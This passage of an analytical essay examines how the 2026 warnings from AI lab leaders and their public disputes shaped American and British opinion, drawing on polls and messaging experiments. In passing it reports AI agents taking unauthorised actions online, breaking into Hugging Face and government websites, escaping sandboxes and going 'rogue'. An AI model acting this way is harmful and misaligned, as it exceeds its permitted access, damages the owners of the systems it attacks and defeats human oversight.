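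The incidents that got less attention may be the best material for testing whether the warnings made a difference. Kahn reported that by late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more cases in which its agents took unauthorised actions online, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Some of these incidents must have been about equally serious, and well-known people will have spoken out about only a few. If officials acted on those few and ignored the rest, the warnings made a difference. Researchers would have to judge how serious each incident was without knowing how officials responded, since an incident tends to look more serious once a senator has complained about it.

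## How warnings and disputes among lab leaders affect public understanding

The warnings of September 2026 reached most Americans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight, according to Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026). But following the news could mean reading Amodei's essay or only glancing at a headline, so the figure shows little more than that people had heard the warnings.

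A warning can change how aware people are of a risk, how worried they are, how well their beliefs fit the evidence, and how much they trust the speaker. These can change independently. Someone who hears that AI agents "escaped" may become very worried while wrongly picturing robots. Someone else may think Amodei is only trying to sell shares and still decide that his company's AI is dangerous.

Accuracy is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Pollsters could ask narrower questions that do have answers, such as whether anyone had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, or roughly what share of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. But the September polls mostly asked about worry, policy and trust, so they are much better evidence of how people felt about AI than of whether they understood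 it.

An earlier poll suggests that many people haven't worked out a single view of AI. In October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov questioned 1,770 American adults, and Android Central reported that most thought AI would destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since both groups are majorities, some people must hold both beliefs. The two are compatible, because a system less intelligent than humans could still help somebody start a war, but Amodei and MIRI describe a different danger.

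### Worry about extinction

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. That November, the figure was 43 per cent of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024, it had fallen to 36 per cent of 1,110 adults, MarketingProfs reported.

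The level of public worry doesn't simply follow the warnings. The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit both came between the first two of these polls. They may have raised worry for a few weeks, but any such effect had gone by late November. YouGov found that worry then rose again between March and the middle of 2025, more than a year before Amodei called for a slowdown.

Concern about AI has divided along political lines since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent. The gap may be quite new. In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally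 concerned about AI in daily life*. By 18–21 September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

President Trump's view that the danger is a hoax is an obvious possible explanation, because people often take their opinion of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they like. But the cues from Republicans are mixed. Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, has called for federal action on AI, and Senator Cruz called the risk scary. A comparison between 2023 and 2026 also can't show how much of the liberals' rise came in September.

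Survey answers about AI risk depend heavily on how the question is worded. "How concerned are you?" can mean "How likely do you think it is?" or "How bad would it be?", so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely may truthfully say they are very concerned about it. The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about likelihood between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27 per cent said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Yet only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

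A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and still did not put AI among their top priorities. They may still care about it, since a person can care about something that ranks below their rent. They may have expected extinction far in the future, seen nothing they could do about it, or given a pollster an answer they had never thought through. How best to warn them depends on the reason. A nearer date would change the priorities of people who expect extinction in the distant future, whereas people who feel helpless need something to do.

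Softer wording in poll questions produces higher figures. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The words "could potentially" make this statement easier to agree with than YouGov's. Headlines can then exaggerate the results. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, which is a weaker response than terror.

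### Support for slowing down

The September warnings do not seem to have changed many minds about the pace of AI, since answers to similar questions asked before and after them differ little.

| Opinion of American adults | Earlier in 2026 | September 2026 | Same pollster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing or developing too fast | 63% (February) | 64% | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% | Yes |
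| AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August) | 39% | Yes |

The February figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The September figure comes from a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The two figures are similar partly by chance, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the later survey picked an answer. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 75 per cent in February and about 65 per cent in September. The comparison gives no sign of a surge in concern, though it doesn't show that the warnings made people calmer either. In a YouGov poll of 9–11 May, 71 per cent had already said AI was moving too fast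 (YouGov, 2026).

The figures on harm are better for judging change, because Quinnipiac asked the same question both times. The large rise in those figures came earlier, from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos polls between August and September may be chance. Each poll of that size has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between two of them has a margin of about four.

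Most people had wanted caution well before the companies' leaders asked for it. Fox News reported that 8 in 10 American voters in December 2025 preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The following September, 73 per cent of adults in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead. The two questions differ, so the lower figure is not evidence that support fell. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, though it is a campaign group that had organised the 2023 pause letter and so had an interest in that result. On this subject, Amodei and Altman seem to have moved towards the public's view at least as much as the public moved towards theirs.

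Americans were more divided about how much to slow AI development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent said slowing it would be good, 13 per cent said it would be bad, and about a third weren't sure or didn't answer. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people wanted AI slowed but not stopped. That is closer to Amodei's position than to MIRI's, although few respondents were probably thinking of either.

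These polls may have missed a change in how strongly people felt. When 8 in 10 people already want caution, a warning can't raise that share much, but it can turn a mild preference into one that decides a vote. Repeating The Argument's question about top issues would test this. If the share naming AI rose from 6 per cent in early June to 15 per cent by October, the warnings, the break-in at Hugging Face or both probably changed how strongly people felt, which the questions about pace didn't measure. Most of the September polls were also taken within weeks of the warnings, and the experience of 2023 suggests that worry can fade.

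### Believing people one doesn't trust

Few Americans trust the people who gave the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 per cent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had little, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Since 73 per cent were concerned about human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47 per cent must have held both views.

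People tend to believe an admission that hurts the speaker, so a chief executive who calls his own product dangerous may convince listeners who would ignore his praise of it. Distrust of executives may also make people more worried about AI, whatever the executives say. Some people will have got their fear from films, or from Coxon, who had resigned and no longer represented a company. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

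Quinnipiac's March survey, published as *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), can't show whether the warnings lowered trust in lab leaders such as Sam Altman, because it asked 1,397 adults how often they could trust information generated by AI. Only 21 per cent said most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier.

People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust someone else. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to technology companies for deciding how advanced AI develops. But when Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28 per cent, just ahead of state governments and Congress. Only 11 per cent chose the president. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI,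 but few thought that either party had an advantage on the issue. Anyone who warns about AI and then calls for the government to handle it is therefore asking a sceptical audience to trust a second institution it doubts.

### Experiments on warnings

Polls can't isolate the effect of a message, because everybody hears the news at the same time. To measure that effect, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about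 catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of Sarah Shoker's charge, that talk of extinction stops people thinking about other dangers. The September polling is at least compatible with that evidence. After weeks of news about rogue agents, 52 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents were still more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves.

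Shoker's charge could still hold for institutions, which the experiments didn't test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute and notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. People can worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. To test for this effect, researchers would have to measure the number of hearings and grants and the amount of news coverage before and after major warnings. The experiments also differ from real life because participants saw a few headlines and answered a questionnaire immediately, while the public encounters the same message for months and hears opponents respond to it.

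Knowing which messenger works best would be at least as useful. Researchers could give random groups the same warning and attribute it to Amodei, to an employee who had resigned, to an academic such as Bengio, or to nobody. They would then measure worry, trust and factual knowledge separately, and again a month later. Asking people whom they trust is a weak substitute, since people don't always know what persuades them.

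The month's delay matters because the effect of a source's credibility can fade over time. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave American students articles on subjects such as atomic submarines and attributed the same text to either a trusted or a distrusted source. The trusted source at first changed opinions about three times as often. Four weeks later the difference had gone, apparently because students remembered the argument but had stopped connecting it with its source. Later researchers found that this happens only under certain conditions, and it may not apply to warnings about superintelligence. Still, the result suggests that a distrusted chief executive could have more influence in the long run than polls on trust imply.

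Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 British adults and tested five policy messages rather than warnings. It concludes that people in Britain have already formed strong and mostly protective views, which are broadly consistent across groups. If so, most people there who hear a warning will already agree with it. In a YouGov survey of 1,287 British adults in December 2025, 75 per cent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a further increase in concern around the warnings of September 2026.

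### What quarrels between leaders might do

In April 2026, Altman publicly called Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos fear-based marketing. Disputes like this between people who should know the subject could make the science look unsettled, lower trust in everyone involved, or draw attention away from the technical question. The best experiments on all three effects come from climate, health, economics and politics, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI.

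Climate research gives the clearest numbers on how apparent disagreement among experts affects the public. Van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, asked about 2,000 Americans to estimate how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Telling people that 97 per cent agree raised their estimates by about 20 percentage points. Showing others a petition that claimed thousands of scientists disagreed lowered their estimates by about 9 points. People who saw both messages ended up almost where they had started.

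Quoting one expert on each side of a question may obscure a consensus even when people also see an accurate count of experts. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed participants how many economists took each side of various questions. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side, and they were worse at telling the questions on which economists nearly all agreed from those that divided them. News about AI often quotes one famous person who is alarmed and another who isn't.

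The comparison with climate is limited because climate scientists agree, while AI researchers are divided about extinction. A reader who learns of this division by watching Yann LeCun contradict Geoffrey Hinton is better informed. The April quarrel could mislead people in a narrower way. Altman attacked the motive for the warning and the decision to limit the model to a few organisations. A listener could easily have concluded that he thought the hacking ability was invented, even though his own company was restricting models for the same reason.

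Barnes and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, gave readers a scientific claim followed by criticism of the scientist behind it. An allegation that the scientist had a conflict of interest lowered belief in the claim about as much as an allegation of faked data. Calling the scientist sloppy or badly educated made little difference. If people treat company leaders the same way, critics can weaken belief in a warning by saying "he only says this to sell it," without offering any evidence about the model.

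Attacks may also hurt the attacker, but this is less certain. In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) combined 111 studies and found that attacks did not reliably win votes and slightly lowered people's trust in government. AI companies may have more to lose from this than politicians do, because one of two disliked candidates still takes office, while citizens who dislike both Altman and Amodei can ask for laws restricting both of their companies. Some of the loss of trust may be deserved. If a company's motives are mixed, an attack that makes people notice this gives them a more accurate view of the company, provided they don't also conclude that the danger is false.

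The evidence on personal rivalry comes mainly from elections. For *Spiral of Cynicism* (1997), Cappella and Jamieson gave Americans news stories about the same political events, some focused on the issues and others on who was winning and by what tactics. The stories about tactics made readers more cynical. A feud between two chief executives lends itself to stories about tactics, which are much easier to write than an explanation of how an AI agent escapes a sandbox.

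### April's quarrel and September's agreement

The April quarrel gave reporters an insult, a comparison with bomb shelters, and two rivals who used to work together. It also raised the testable question of whether Mythos could do what Anthropic said. Some coverage addressed this directly. By the end of that month, Axios was reporting British government tests showing that an OpenAI model could do much the same. Readers learned more about the danger from that story than from the bomb-shelter remark.

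In September the leaders agreed, but the coverage varied. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story from 14 September, opens with the leaders' statements and then explains the subject. It describes what an agent does when it "goes rogue", lists the break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and mentions that people had switched off some of the guardrails. It distinguishes a loss of control from misuse by criminals or hostile states, and cites Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would eventually take control. It says that "no one knows" whether the fears are reasonable.

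Thirteen days later, another Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, was mostly about what the companies had to gain, and quoted David Sacks on the "Doomer Industrial Complex". In Fortune, Umoh asked the moral question of whether people who fear what their company is building should leave or try to change it from inside, using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice".

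The question of motive remained even after the leaders agreed. In April a rival had raised it, and readers could discount what he said because he was a rival. In September no rival was raising it, so reporters did, and they asked it about both companies. That was arguably fairer, but it means leaders who stop quarrelling can't assume the press will take their word about their motives.

A handful of articles can't show what most people read, and the two months differed in more than how the leaders treated each other. By September, several companies' models had broken into real systems, so reporters had far more to explain. A proper comparison would take every AI story from the same set of outlets in the two weeks after each event and count the paragraphs about what the models did, the leaders' relations, and money. It would also need a month with an incident but no agreement. August 2026 might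 work, since OpenAI's break-in was recent news and the joint calls for a slowdown had not yet come.

### Does use teach better than warnings?

OpenAI's rival theory is that people learn what AI is like by using it. Americans' growing use of AI offers a rough test of this. Between April and November 2025, the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 per cent, while the share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 per cent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Quinnipiac found that the share using AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37 to 51 per cent in the year to March 2026. Over the same year, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, by 11 percentage points.

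So greater use of AI has not reassured the country as a whole. This doesn't show that using AI causes worry, because the people who started using it may not be the ones who changed their minds, and a good deal of news also reached everyone that year.

Comparisons between individuals don't show that familiarity with AI reassures people either, although they measure how much people say they know about AI, not how much they use it. In YouGov's poll at the end of 2024, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all adults, MarketingProfs reported. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked people how much they felt they knew about AI, and then how they felt about it.

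| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat excited | Trust its information most or almost all of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 44% | 25% |
| A good amount | 39% | 44% | 26% |
| Just some | 35% | 37% | 19% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 12% | 12% |

People who feel they know a lot about AI are more worried about it, more excited by it and somewhat readier to trust what it tells them. This fits the idea that familiarity makes AI seem powerful, in both helpful and harmful ways, better than the idea that it makes AI seem safe. But people rated their own knowledge, and someone who has watched many alarming videos may feel well informed. Worry can also come first and lead people to read about AI or try it. Age also complicates the comparison, because the youngest adults claim the most knowledge and their attitudes cooled the most in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

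Worry can also reduce use. In Britain, 42 per cent of people deliberately limit how much they use AI, largely because of privacy and security, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). If worried people avoid AI, users will look calmer than non-users even if using it has taught them nothing about its risks. An experiment would separate these effects better than more surveys would. Researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users a paid subscription and some help for three months, then ask both halves about everyday errors, jobs and catastrophe.

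Such an experiment would probably find that use teaches people about common faults. Anyone who asks a chatbot about their own trade will soon find a mistake, and will learn more from it about such faults than from any warning. But experience can mislead people about rare events. Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, let some people learn the odds of simple gambles by trying them repeatedly and told others the odds outright. Those who learned by trying gave rare outcomes less weight than the odds warranted, partly because many of them had never seen one. If a result comes up once in ten tries on average, a person who tries seven times has nearly an even chance of never seeing it.

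A chatbot user's own experience is weak evidence about rare dangers. Suppose a model does something seriously alarming once in 10,000 conversations. Someone who has 1,000 conversations with it has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing such behaviour. Sharing experiences doesn't help users judge the risk of a catastrophe that would happen once and affect everybody, because none of them will have seen it before it happens.

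People who judge AI by the products they use also don't see unreleased models. No customer had ever used the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, so a person could talk to ChatGPT every day for years without learning anything about it.

Warnings create the opposite bias, because people who only read about a rare danger tend to give it too much weight, as many do with plane crashes and sharks. Heavy users of AI who ignore the news may therefore underrate the chance of a catastrophe, and people who follow the news closely but never use AI may overrate it. Detailed public reports of near misses would help both groups more than further essays or free access to ChatGPT, because they describe real rare events and how often they happened.
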